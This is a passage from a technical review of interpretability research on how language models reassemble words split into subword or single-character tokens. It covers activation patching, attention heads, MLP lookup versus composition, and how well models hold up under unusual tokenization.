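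On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences in Llama 2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they made up less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. In Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". The effect is clear on average, but the score is a poor way to identify which individual words a model represents as wholes.

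"Erasure" is also a strong term for what the probes measured, because a linear probe can fail when information has merely changed form. The Patchscopes results suggest that some of it has. The model can often write out all the pieces of a word from the last piece's vector, so that vector must still contain enough to produce the spelling. One explanation that fits both findings is that a single representation of the word replaces the separate records of its pieces. But both findings describe what researchers can read from a vector, and neither shows that losing the separate records helps the model.

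Feucht and colleagues tested only familiar names and ordinary text. If erasure depends on recognizing a word, it should be weaker for a misspelling the model doesn't recognize. Testing this would provide a useful comparison with the typo results.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which tests how models represent words and their grammatical forms, uses only the last piece's vector when a word is split. This method could underestimate how well a model represents words like the 22.6% that Kaplan and colleagues could not recover from the last piece.

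### Differences between model families

Models may not all combine pieces in the same way. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared six models on 3,432 English words. Each word was a single token that could also be split into two valid tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They gave each model the two pieces separately, added the resulting vectors, and compared the sum with the vector for the whole word.

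The sums and the whole-word vectors may be arranged in the same way but point in different directions. Peng and colleagues therefore first looked for the best rotation or reflection between them, using a method called Procrustes analysis:

*W*\* = the orthogonal matrix *W* that minimizes ‖*WX* − *Y*‖

*X* contains the sums, *Y* contains the whole-word vectors, and "orthogonal" means that *W* preserves all lengths and angles. The researchers found *W*\* from 2,745 of the words. For the other 687, they checked how often the rotated sum was closest to the correct whole-word vector. Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying or subtracting them. The models formed three groups. The researchers also repeated the test with both pieces in the same input and tried to predict each word's length from the vectors.

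| Models | Match when the pieces are separate | Match when the pieces are together | Information about word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | High throughout the network | Similar pattern, generally higher | Fairly stable |
| Falcon, Qwen 2.5 | High at first, falls in later layers | Higher in later layers | Fades in the middle, returns near the end |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate for the embeddings, then very low | High in the middle layers | Fades fastest |

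The groups were the same in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the differences must arise earlier, in the main training. Peng and colleagues suspect the mix of training data is the cause, but the developers have not published enough detail to check. In all six models, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", than for words without them, such as "limit". Even in the Llama models, a simple classifier could use the summed vectors to separate these two types of word with a score above 80%, compared with about 56% for guessing.

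Peng and colleagues conclude that the groups use different strategies for composing words. The separate-pieces test is weak evidence for this, because attention cannot combine the pieces. It measures how the model arranges its vectors, which could differ between two models that merge words in the same way. The test with both pieces together is closer to normal reading, but the second piece's vector may already represent the whole word. The sum could then match because of that vector alone, without the model doing anything like addition. The strong match in the middle layers of the Llama models would fit this explanation, since Kaplan and colleagues found whole-word representations at the last piece in the middle layers of Llama 2-7B.

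The word-length results may matter more for misspellings. A model that keeps information about a word's form in its middle layers has more information to draw on if it needs to reconsider an odd spelling there. But Peng and colleagues tested only correctly spelt English words split into two pieces, so whether such models handle typos better is unknown.

### Detokenization as the first of four stages

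For Lad and colleagues, the rebuilding of words is the first of four stages that together describe what a language model does from its first layer to its last. They based the stages on models from five families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens; changes to the first layer are catastrophic |
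| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from the context | Probes distinguish the senses of a word such as "bank" best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns this meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common in the last layers |

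The layer deletions and swaps are causal tests. Outside the sensitive first and last layers, models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. The names of the stages, however, are based mostly on correlational evidence, such as probes and attention patterns. The damage from deleting the first layer does not show that the model needs detokenization, because Lad and colleagues place word-building after that layer. Kaplan and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence by ablating selected MLP outputs, which bears on whether MLP layers look up words or compose them.

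The stages also overlap. Artificially split words were easiest to recover at layer 15 of 32, well into the layers that Lad and colleagues associate with building up meaning. They caution that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can share a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average path. Misspelt words may be an example. About 40% of them matched the intended word at the best single layer, but 66% did so in at least one layer, so the depth at which the model recovers a misspelling must vary considerably from word to word.

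## How attention and feed-forward layers rebuild a split word

A model can represent a whole word at the position of its last piece. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching in Llama 2-7B to trace the components that build this representation. They describe two steps, both mainly in layer 1. Attention heads bring information about the earlier piece to the position of the last piece, and the MLP layer then combines it with information about the last piece.

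### Scoring how well a model reads a split word

Busigin and Pinter took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and cut them into valid tokens. They ran the model on the pieces and separately on the whole word, each time with only a start-of-text marker in front. Their score, called canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual streams at the last position of the two runs:

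canonicity = (*h* · *w*) ÷ (‖*h*‖ × ‖*w*‖)

Here *h* is the vector at the last piece, *w* is the vector for the whole word, and the double bars mean the ordinary length of a vector. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers compare them in layer 30, the second-to-last, because similarity in that layer best indicated whether the model would make the same predictions for both inputs.

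In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, which averaged 0.97, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as after the whole word in 78% of cases. In the lowest fifth, which averaged 0.65, it was the same in only 24%. Two splits of one word can have very different results:

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| "shown" | (whole word) | "in" (21%) |
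| "sh" + "own" | 0.96 | "in" (20%) |
| "show" + "n" | 0.29 | "ights" (4%) |
| "cried" | (whole word) | "out" (13%) |
| "c" + "ried" | 0.92 | "out" (15%) |
| "cr" + "ied" | 0.29 | "ie" (42%) |

A human reader would more naturally divide "shown" into "show" and "n", but the model seems to treat the "n" as the start of a new word, such as "nights". These examples are extreme cases, because Busigin and Pinter picked them from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst splits.

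A low canonicity score doesn't always mean that the model has lost the word, because the model might represent it in a different form that later layers can still use.

### Pairs of words that share a piece

To find out which component is responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired splits the model handles well with splits it handles badly. The two splits in each pair share one piece. For Llama 2-7B, they used 12,663 pairs, all with a canonicity difference of at least 0.3.

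Some pairs of split words share their last piece, such as "po" + "or", which the model handles well, and "err" + "or", which it handles badly. Both runs start from the same embedding at "or", and an MLP layer has no access to other positions, so any difference between the runs at "or" must come through attention.

In the other kind of pair, the first piece is the same, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The heads have the same earlier piece to copy from in both runs, so their contributions should be nearly equal. The difference between the runs has to come from the last piece and how the MLP layers process it.

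The researchers copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how far the failed run moved towards the whole word from the successful run, so patching "err" + "or" should make its final vector more like the one for "poor":

gap closed = (score after patching − score of the failed split) ÷ (score of the successful split − score of the failed split)

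For pairs with different first pieces, the average scores were 0.44 for the failed split, 0.91 for the successful one and 0.69 after patching the attention output of layer 1. The patch closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%. For pairs with the same first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed just over half.

The 1% figure follows almost directly from the design. The two attention outputs in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.948, so the patch replaced a vector with a near copy. The figure confirms that the pairing works, but it is not separate evidence about what attention does.

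The MLP result is harder to interpret because the last pieces differ in these pairs, so the MLP's output would differ even if it depended only on the last piece. Patching in the MLP output from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, but an unrelated word usually has a different last piece too. The result shows that the layer 1 MLP contributes a great deal to the word's representation, but it is weaker evidence that the MLP does so by combining the two pieces.

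The attention patch also raised the model's agreement with the successful word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, and the MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. The successful splits reached 60.4% and 64.0%. Patches from unrelated words barely changed agreement.

Copying the entire residual stream at the last position closed 60.5% of the gap after layer 1 and more than 80% after layer 2. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that split words match the original word's embedding most often in layer 15, because the two experiments measure different things. The patching result means that by layer 2 the last position holds enough information for the rest of the network to complete the word's representation, but the finished representation may not exist there yet.

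### Three heads that carry most of the signal

In layer 1, head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24, 27 and 28 together closed 39%. These three heads, out of 32 in the layer, therefore account for nearly three quarters of the attention effect. Unlike an attention map, this result is direct evidence that the heads help rebuild the word.

Comparing the heads' outputs for different words helps to separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the value vectors:

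| Component in layer 1 | Similarity of outputs, same first piece | Similarity of outputs, different first pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All heads together | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Two words with the same first piece have the same value vector at that position, but their different last pieces can lead to different queries and attention weights. Even so, head 27 writes nearly the same vector for both words, and a very different one when the first piece changes. Its output therefore encodes the first piece almost independently of the last. This fits the proposal that the value vectors carry the identity of the earlier piece and that something after the heads has to combine it with the last one.

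These inputs contain only a start marker and two pieces, so the heads have little else to attend to. In running text, they must also pick out the right piece from all the earlier tokens, which this comparison does not test.

Busigin and Pinter checked whether layer 1 attention has the same effect on ordinary words. They built 1,000 two-word sequences in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", and applied the same patch at the second word. Two words have no single-token form to compare with, so they measured movement towards the successful run's layer 30 vector. By this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs. Layer 1 attention also carries information between words, but its effect was about eight times as large inside a split word.

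The control doesn't show what happens with words that form a unit, such as a person's first name and surname. In a 2023 post on how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the surname, much as the Llama heads bring "po" to "or". A control with pairs like "Michael Jordan" would show whether the Llama heads respond only to split words or to any tokens that belong together.

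### Relays in longer words

Longer words need more layers, but not in proportion to their length. For a word split into two pieces, the residual stream at the last position closes 80% of the gap by layer 2. A three-piece word reaches that point at layer 5, and a six-piece word at layer 6.

Busigin and Pinter suspected that the middle pieces help pass information along. They tested this with pairs such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in their first piece. The tokens "ic" and "ipa" are the same in both runs, so any difference in the residual streams at their positions comes from information that attention has already brought from "ant" or "part".

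This time the researchers replaced the residual stream at a middle position in the successful run with the one from the failed run. The score at the last piece fell, so the last piece must have been using information from the first piece held at the middle positions. In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each step to the right. We would expect this pattern if the information moves along the word in stages.

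Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity most at layer 2, by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The joint effect was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the effects of replacing each position separately, which suggests that the positions partly compensate for one another when only one is replaced.

Even so, most of the score remained. The last piece can also attend directly to the first, as the subjoiner head in Pythia does, so a relay is probably an additional route. However, the relays may contribute more than 21%, because the researchers damaged one layer at a time and the middle positions could collect the information again in the next layer.

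The distance between pieces matters as well as their number. In 4,609 pairs of three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the last position reached 80% by layer 3, two layers earlier than when the first piece differed.

### Fast and slow models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, the MLP's contribution peaked during or just after the layers in which attention still drew on the first piece. The models needed very different numbers of layers, and the number varied with how each model encodes token positions.

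Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, a method called learned absolute encoding. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place, so that the attention score depends on the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the score in proportion to the distance. The table gives the first layer at which the last position closed 80% of the gap:

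| Positional encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize this as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. The models do not divide this way by width, depth, training data or tokenizer type. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share training data and a tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, but size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the slowest model was the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, which uses learned positions.

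The researchers suggest that a head with access to relative positions can attend sharply to the previous piece in one step, while learned absolute positions require more layers because the model must first compute which position is the previous one. They have not tested this explanation.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports the first half of it. Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair at its own speed. The paper proves that a head can use these rotations to put as much of its weight as it likes on the previous token. For a single pair of entries, a suitable head gives a token at distance *r* the score

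score = *A* × cos(*g*(*r* − 1))

where *g* is the rotation per token in radians and *A* depends on the lengths of the query and key. With *g* = 1 and *A* = 10, the current token scores 5.4, the previous token 10, and the two before that 5.4 and −4.2. Softmax turns these scores into a weight of 98% on the previous token. A larger *A* would sharpen it further. With a very slow rotation, such as *g* = 1/10,000, the four scores would be almost identical and the head could not tell the positions apart. One fast rotation is not enough either, because the cosine repeats about every six tokens, so the head has to use several speeds together.

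Gemma 7B's first layer has a head of this kind that relies mostly on the fastest rotations. The paper also proves that a head with no positional encoding cannot do the same, since a repeated token would have the same key wherever it occurred. But the paper does not examine learned absolute positions, which are the other part of the explanation.

### Position and word pieces in GPT-2

The weight analysis by Kamoda and colleagues complicates the explanation, because the model they studied, the smallest version of GPT-2, has learned absolute positions. Besides the affinity between tokens, the attention score in its first layer includes two terms that depend only on position:

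comparison of the two positions = *p*ᵢ W *p*ⱼ ÷ (σᵢσⱼ)

preference for the earlier position = *b* *p*ⱼ ÷ σⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the learned vectors for the current and earlier positions, *b* comes from a constant that the head adds to its queries, and W and σ are defined as in the affinity formula. The first term varies in waves but is high for nearby positions, and the second rises almost steadily from the start of the text towards the current token. After softmax, their sum puts most of the weight on the closest tokens.

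In head 1, the preference for identical tokens outweighed these position terms on real text. Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. The two position terms, the token affinity, and a term that depends only on the earlier token had relatively large effects. In head 7, this last term is larger for rare tokens than for common ones, with a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency.

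Learned positions therefore do not prevent a model from attending to neighbouring tokens in its first layer. Yet in the two larger versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Perhaps these heads attend more to nearby tokens in general, and the signal from the right piece is too diluted to be of much use. The smallest GPT-2 may also differ from the larger ones. Training two models that differ only in their positional encoding would be a direct test.

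### Predicting which splits will fail

If the early layers do most of the work, the residual stream there should already show whether the model has read a split successfully. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple linear probe. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early-layer vectors of each group at the last piece, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

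*d* = (average of successful splits − average of failed splits) ÷ the length of that difference

A new split's score is the dot product of its vector with *d*. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, the probe reached 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, its score fell to chance. A direction learned from isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. It became less accurate in deeper layers, where the last position also collects information from the surrounding text. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

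These figures are for an easier task than detecting every misread word, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of splits. The probe may also rely partly on the last piece itself, since a single letter such as the "n" in "show" + "n" could be a warning sign whatever comes before it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy rises over the early layers and levels off at about the depth where the patching experiments show the information has arrived.

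### Does the model look words up or put them together?

According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention gathers the pieces of a split word, and the MLP layers then retrieve the word from a store of known words. Busigin and Pinter argue instead that the MLP composes the word from the information it receives.

The retrieval view draws on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write an MLP layer, leaving out a constant, as

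output = the sum of max(*x* · *k*ᵢ, 0) × *v*ᵢ over all entries *i*

The layer compares the input *x* with each pattern *k*ᵢ and adds the content *v*ᵢ if that pattern is present. In a 16-layer model, human experts found recognizable patterns for all 160 entries that Geva and colleagues sampled. One entry responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to mentions of military bases.

Kaplan and colleagues found signs of such a store for words. They repeated their typo experiment but compared the original word's embedding with the output of each MLP layer rather than with the residual stream. In 70% of cases the word was the closest match in at least one layer, usually a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

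The researchers then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. This test is somewhat circular, because they removed the outputs that resembled the word and then measured how much the result resembled it.

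A second test avoids that problem. The model had to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split in two. It answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name, so the model clearly uses the matching outputs later. But the word would match its embedding equally well whether the MLP layers composed it or retrieved it, so the experiment shows that these layers supply the word but not how they produce it.

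Busigin and Pinter's argument for composition rests on an experiment in which they scaled the MLP's output up and down. Canonicity changed smoothly, without the sudden jump one might expect if the model either retrieved a stored word or did not. This is weak evidence, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, so the change could be smooth even if retrieval were all or nothing. Suppose the residual stream holds (1, 0), the whole word's vector is (0, 1), and the MLP retrieves a stored vector (0, 2) in a single step. Multiplying the stored vector by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and adding it to the residual stream gives cosine similarities to the whole word's vector of 0, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89.

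Varying the MLP's input would be more informative. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did something similar with whole prompts, moving the residual stream after the first layer in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts were similar, the final output changed at a nearly constant rate. When they were dissimilar, it hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Researchers could move the attention signal at "or" from its value for "err" to its value for "po" in the same way and record the next MLP's output. A jump would be evidence for retrieval. A smooth change would be evidence for composition, though a store with many partly matching entries could also produce one.

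The two positions are closer than the words "retrieve" and "compose" suggest, because both describe the output as a blend of many learned parts. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say that it combines several vectors, unlike a dictionary with one entry per word. Geva and colleagues found that hundreds of entries were active at once in a typical layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

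The model's representation of the whole word also cannot be a plain sum of its pieces. Google DeepMind's team illustrate this with athletes' names. If a model only added up first names and surnames, "Michael Jordan" plus "Tim Duncan" would equal "Michael Duncan" plus "Tim Jordan", and the model could not identify only the first two as basketball players. The team first proposed that individual neurons each recognize particular combinations of names and directly supply the facts about them. Their experiments ruled this out, because later MLP layers depended on the results of earlier ones, and different facts about Michael Jordan relied on different neurons. The early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. If word pieces work in the same way, familiarity with a particular combination already matters in the first few layers, which a purely general method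 of composition would not explain.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the poor match between separate pieces and whole words in Llama 3 and 3.1 may also indicate more memorization. Most likely, the MLP layers combine pieces by general rules where these work and rely on stored combinations elsewhere. New but regular words would be a good test, since a model can compose them but cannot have stored them.

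### Words with no single-token form

Busigin and Pinter could test only words that have a single-token form. These are mostly common words, and they rarely or never appear in pieces during training. Rare words, technical terms and many names are always split, and it is unknown whether the model rebuilds them in the same way. Training on those particular pieces could make the process faster or more dependent on memory.

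The process may also fail more often outside common English words. Mehta and colleagues used Kaplan and colleagues' method to look for new vocabulary items. In languages with little training data, they failed to recover about a third of the candidates from the model's internal vectors, and the problem was far worse in smaller models.

All the words in the patching experiments were also spelt correctly. Researchers could use the same method on misspellings, since a misspelling such as "youneg" has an intended word, "young", that is a single token. They could pair misspellings that the model reads well with ones that it reads badly and apply the same patches. That would show whether a typo disrupts the signal from the earlier piece or the step that combines it with the last one.

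## Reading text that arrives one character at a time

If every character is its own token, "unhappiness" arrives in eleven pieces instead of three. The letters are all correct and in order, but ordinary training text is almost never split this way. Many models can still read such input. Yang and colleagues argue that these models rebuild the normal tokens internally, and call this process word recovery.

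### How much accuracy models keep

Zheng and colleagues tested their three instruction-tuned models on character-by-character versions of the 20 benchmarks they had used for random splits. The models kept a little less of their normal performance than with random splits, and they differed widely from one another. The table also gives each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

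| Model | Performance kept, all benchmarks | ARC-Easy, normal tokens | ARC-Easy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.8% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 62.0% | 85.4% | 36.4% |

The share of performance kept overstates the weaker results, because guessing alone scores about 25% on ARC-Easy. OLMo kept 43% of its accuracy there but only 19% of its lead over guessing. Even Qwen did no better than chance on Winograd, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, where its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 45.8%.

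All three models kept more of their performance when writing a short answer than when picking an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their answers in normal tokens, so they soon have some familiar text to draw on.

Splitting text into single characters helps with a few tasks. It raised Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. But it lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on CUTE, a benchmark that also tests spelling, so splitting words into letters doesn't help with every spelling task.

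The losses are larger outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages and six tasks, and reports that when text is split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B loses an average of 41.0% of its accuracy, Gemma-3-12B 20.9% and Qwen3-8B 16.1%. The same Llama model lost about half as much in Zheng and colleagues' English tests. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters.

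Character-level text is also several times longer, which might itself be a problem. To control for this, the multilingual experiments also used random splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the normal text. Most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar boundaries do harm even when the text is about its usual length.

### Scoring word recovery

Yang and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, all instruction-tuned. At each layer, they converted the residual stream at every character into a ranked list of tokens, much as the logit lens does, and kept the top five. They then checked how many of the text's normal tokens appeared in any of these lists:

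recovery score = (1 ÷ |*T*|) × the sum of 1[*t* ∈ *P*] over all tokens *t* in *T*

*T* is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce, and |*T*| is its size. *P* is the set of all tokens in the top-five lists at that layer, and 1[*t* ∈ *P*] is 1 if *t* is in *P* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", which is normally three tokens and here is eleven, counting the spaces. In this invented example, the lists contain relevant tokens at only two positions, the "e" in "the" and the "t" in "cat":

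| Position | Relevant tokens in the top five |
|---|---|
| "e" in "the" | "the" |
| "t" in "cat" | "cat", "sat" |
| "t" in "sat" | none |

All three words appear somewhere, so the score is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. But "sat" appears only at the end of "cat", where the model may be predicting the next word before reading it. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter rule, which counts a token only if it appears in a list at one of its own characters. Under this rule, the example scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. In the real data, the stricter scores were only slightly lower, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

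The length of the lists matters more. Yang and colleagues tried lists of one to twenty tokens, and longer lists always gave higher scores, but the layers at which recovery began and levelled off hardly changed. The score is therefore better for comparing layers within a model than for estimating the proportion of words the model has recovered. Recovery levelled off early in Gemma, while in Qwen and Llama it rose in two stages.

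### Removing the recovered words

To test whether the model uses the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that represents them and measured accuracy on the task. For a single word whose direction is *u*, a vector of length 1, the operation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The vector keeps everything except its component along *u*.

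Task accuracy fell consistently, which is evidence that the model uses the information the decoding method finds. As in Kaplan and colleagues' test with country names, the drop in task accuracy is the informative result, because removing a word's direction is bound to make the word harder to decode. The removal is not perfectly selective, though, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Removing the direction for "cat" also removes some of the stream's information about "kitten".

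### Blocking attention inside a word

The second intervention concerns how the letters come together. Yang and colleagues use the term in-group attention for attention among characters that belong to the same normal token. They blocked it by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax:

score(*j*, *k*) = −∞ for all characters *j* and *k* of the same token

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these positions get no weight. Characters can still attend to other words.

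The researchers varied the layer where the mask started and applied it from there through the last layer. Accuracy dropped substantially when the mask started in the early layers and much less when it started later. An early start also masks more layers, which could account for some of the difference. A separate experiment avoids this problem by masking only the first five layers, and recovery scores fell in all three models and on all four datasets.

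This timing fits Busigin and Pinter's patching results, in which the pieces of a word also merged in the early layers, and longer words took more layers to merge. If that trend holds for words split into single characters, long words should take more layers to recover than short ones.

As written, the formula also covers the case where *j* and *k* are the same character, so it stops a character attending to itself. Yang and colleagues describe the mask as preventing characters from attending to one another, which would not require this. The difference could affect the results because attention weights must sum to 1. Here are invented weights for one head at the "e" of "the":

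| Position attended to | No mask | Mask that spares the character itself | Mask as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "t" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "h" | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| "e" (itself) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Earlier text | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

With the mask as written, the head copies five times as much from earlier text as normal. The "e" stays in the residual stream, but the head adds a lot of unrelated material to it. The same would happen at a comma or the word "a", where there are no letters to join. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from this disruption. The weaker effect in later layers only partly addresses this concern, because early layers are more sensitive to any damage, as Lad and colleagues found when they deleted whole layers. A mask that lets each character attend to itself would be a cleaner test.

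Heads can also bypass the mask. In most tokenizers, the space after "cat" belongs to the next token, so heads at the space can still collect all three letters. Any recovery that remains with the mask in place could have happened this way.

Yang and colleagues masked every head in a layer together and did not identify individual heads, so it is unknown whether the heads that merge normal word pieces also join single characters. Copying the output of one head at a time, as Busigin and Pinter did for split words, could show whether they do.

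### Why recovery does not predict accuracy

The interventions indicate that word recovery matters within each model, but it does not by itself explain the differences in robustness between model families. On ARC-Easy, switching to single characters lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen, 3.5 points for Gemma and 35.8 points for Llama, although Qwen's peak recovery score was lower than Llama's.

The decoding method may work less well on Qwen. The logit lens can miss information that is present, so Qwen may recover many words in a form that doesn't show up in the lists.

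Another is that models differ in what they do with a word once they have recovered it. The clearest evidence comes from comparing base models, which have had only the main training, with instruction-tuned models, which have also trained on example requests and responses. Zheng and colleagues asked both versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words that arrived as single characters. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could recognize the words. But when base models had to answer a whole request written this way, they produced text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome".

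Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that the models mistake the unusual tokens for misspellings. They showed each version of Llama a correctly spelt word split into single-character tokens next to a real misspelling in normal tokens, and asked which was misspelt. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%; chance is 50%. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent errors, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the request looks like.

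Further experiments on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, support this account. After instruction tuning, 79% of the words it wrote in reply to character-level requests were common English words. The figure was 7% when the researchers removed the markers that separate request from response during training, and 18% when they kept the markers but used two halves of a single response in place of a request and its answer. The model apparently needs to learn that the request and the reply are separate turns and need not look alike. Differences in instruction tuning could make one model family more robust than another even if both recover words equally well.

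Examples in the prompt can also help, without any change to the model's weights. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved letter puzzles, then a new one that they had heavily split at random. Accuracy was 72.3% when the examples were in normal tokens and 80.7% when they were also split. On ARC-Easy the gain was smaller, from 73.8% to 76.0%. Models can therefore use abilities they already have to recover at least some of the accuracy they lose on split text.

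A third possibility is that an average over all words hides the few that matter. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested all 526 possible single-token splits in twenty sentences and measured how each changed the probability that OLMo-2-7B gave to a particular continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10%, and 39% of splits raised it. The worst split reduced it to about a fiftieth of its original value. Among the harmful splits, the worst tenth did a third of the total damage.

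Wolf and colleagues also split tokens in sixteen of the sentences, up to twenty times per sentence. The choice of sentence accounted for 43% of the variation in the damage, while the choice of tokens to split accounted for 21%. In nine of the sentences, each further split did more harm than the one before. Two models with the same recovery score could therefore differ greatly in accuracy if one fails on the words that a question depends on.

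### When the ability develops

Instruction tuning seems to teach models to respond well to oddly split text, but they begin learning to read it earlier. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its main training. They gave it programming problems in normal tokens and in random splits, and compared the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

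displacement = ‖average of (*h* for a random split − *h* for normal tokens)‖

The displacement shrank during training at every reported depth except the end of the network, where it grew. This exception may mean little, because only a normalization step, which rescales the vector, separates that last measurement from the one before it. The formula doesn't adjust for the vectors' length, so the figures are hard to compare between layers. They still suggest that the model gradually learns to treat different splits of a text alike, although it is never directly trained to do so.

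Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could solve the problems from randomly split prompts. Success rose slowly during the main training and jumped at instruction tuning. But success with normal tokens rose at the same points, so better programming ability may explain much of the jump. Their measure is also generous because it counts a problem as solved if any one of several splits leads to a correct program.

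### Larger models lose less

Within a model family, size helps. The multilingual experiments compared three sizes of Qwen3 on two tasks with written answers, using random splits:

| Model | Mathematics: normal accuracy | Mathematics: share lost | Reading questions: normal accuracy | Reading questions: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 21.1% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 12.0% |
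| Qwen3-14B | 45.3% | 16.2% | 65.3% | 10.8% |

The mathematics results are more informative because the larger models were hardly better with normal tokens, yet their performance dropped less when the text was split. The smallest model's multiple-choice results are unusable because it often failed to follow the instructions.

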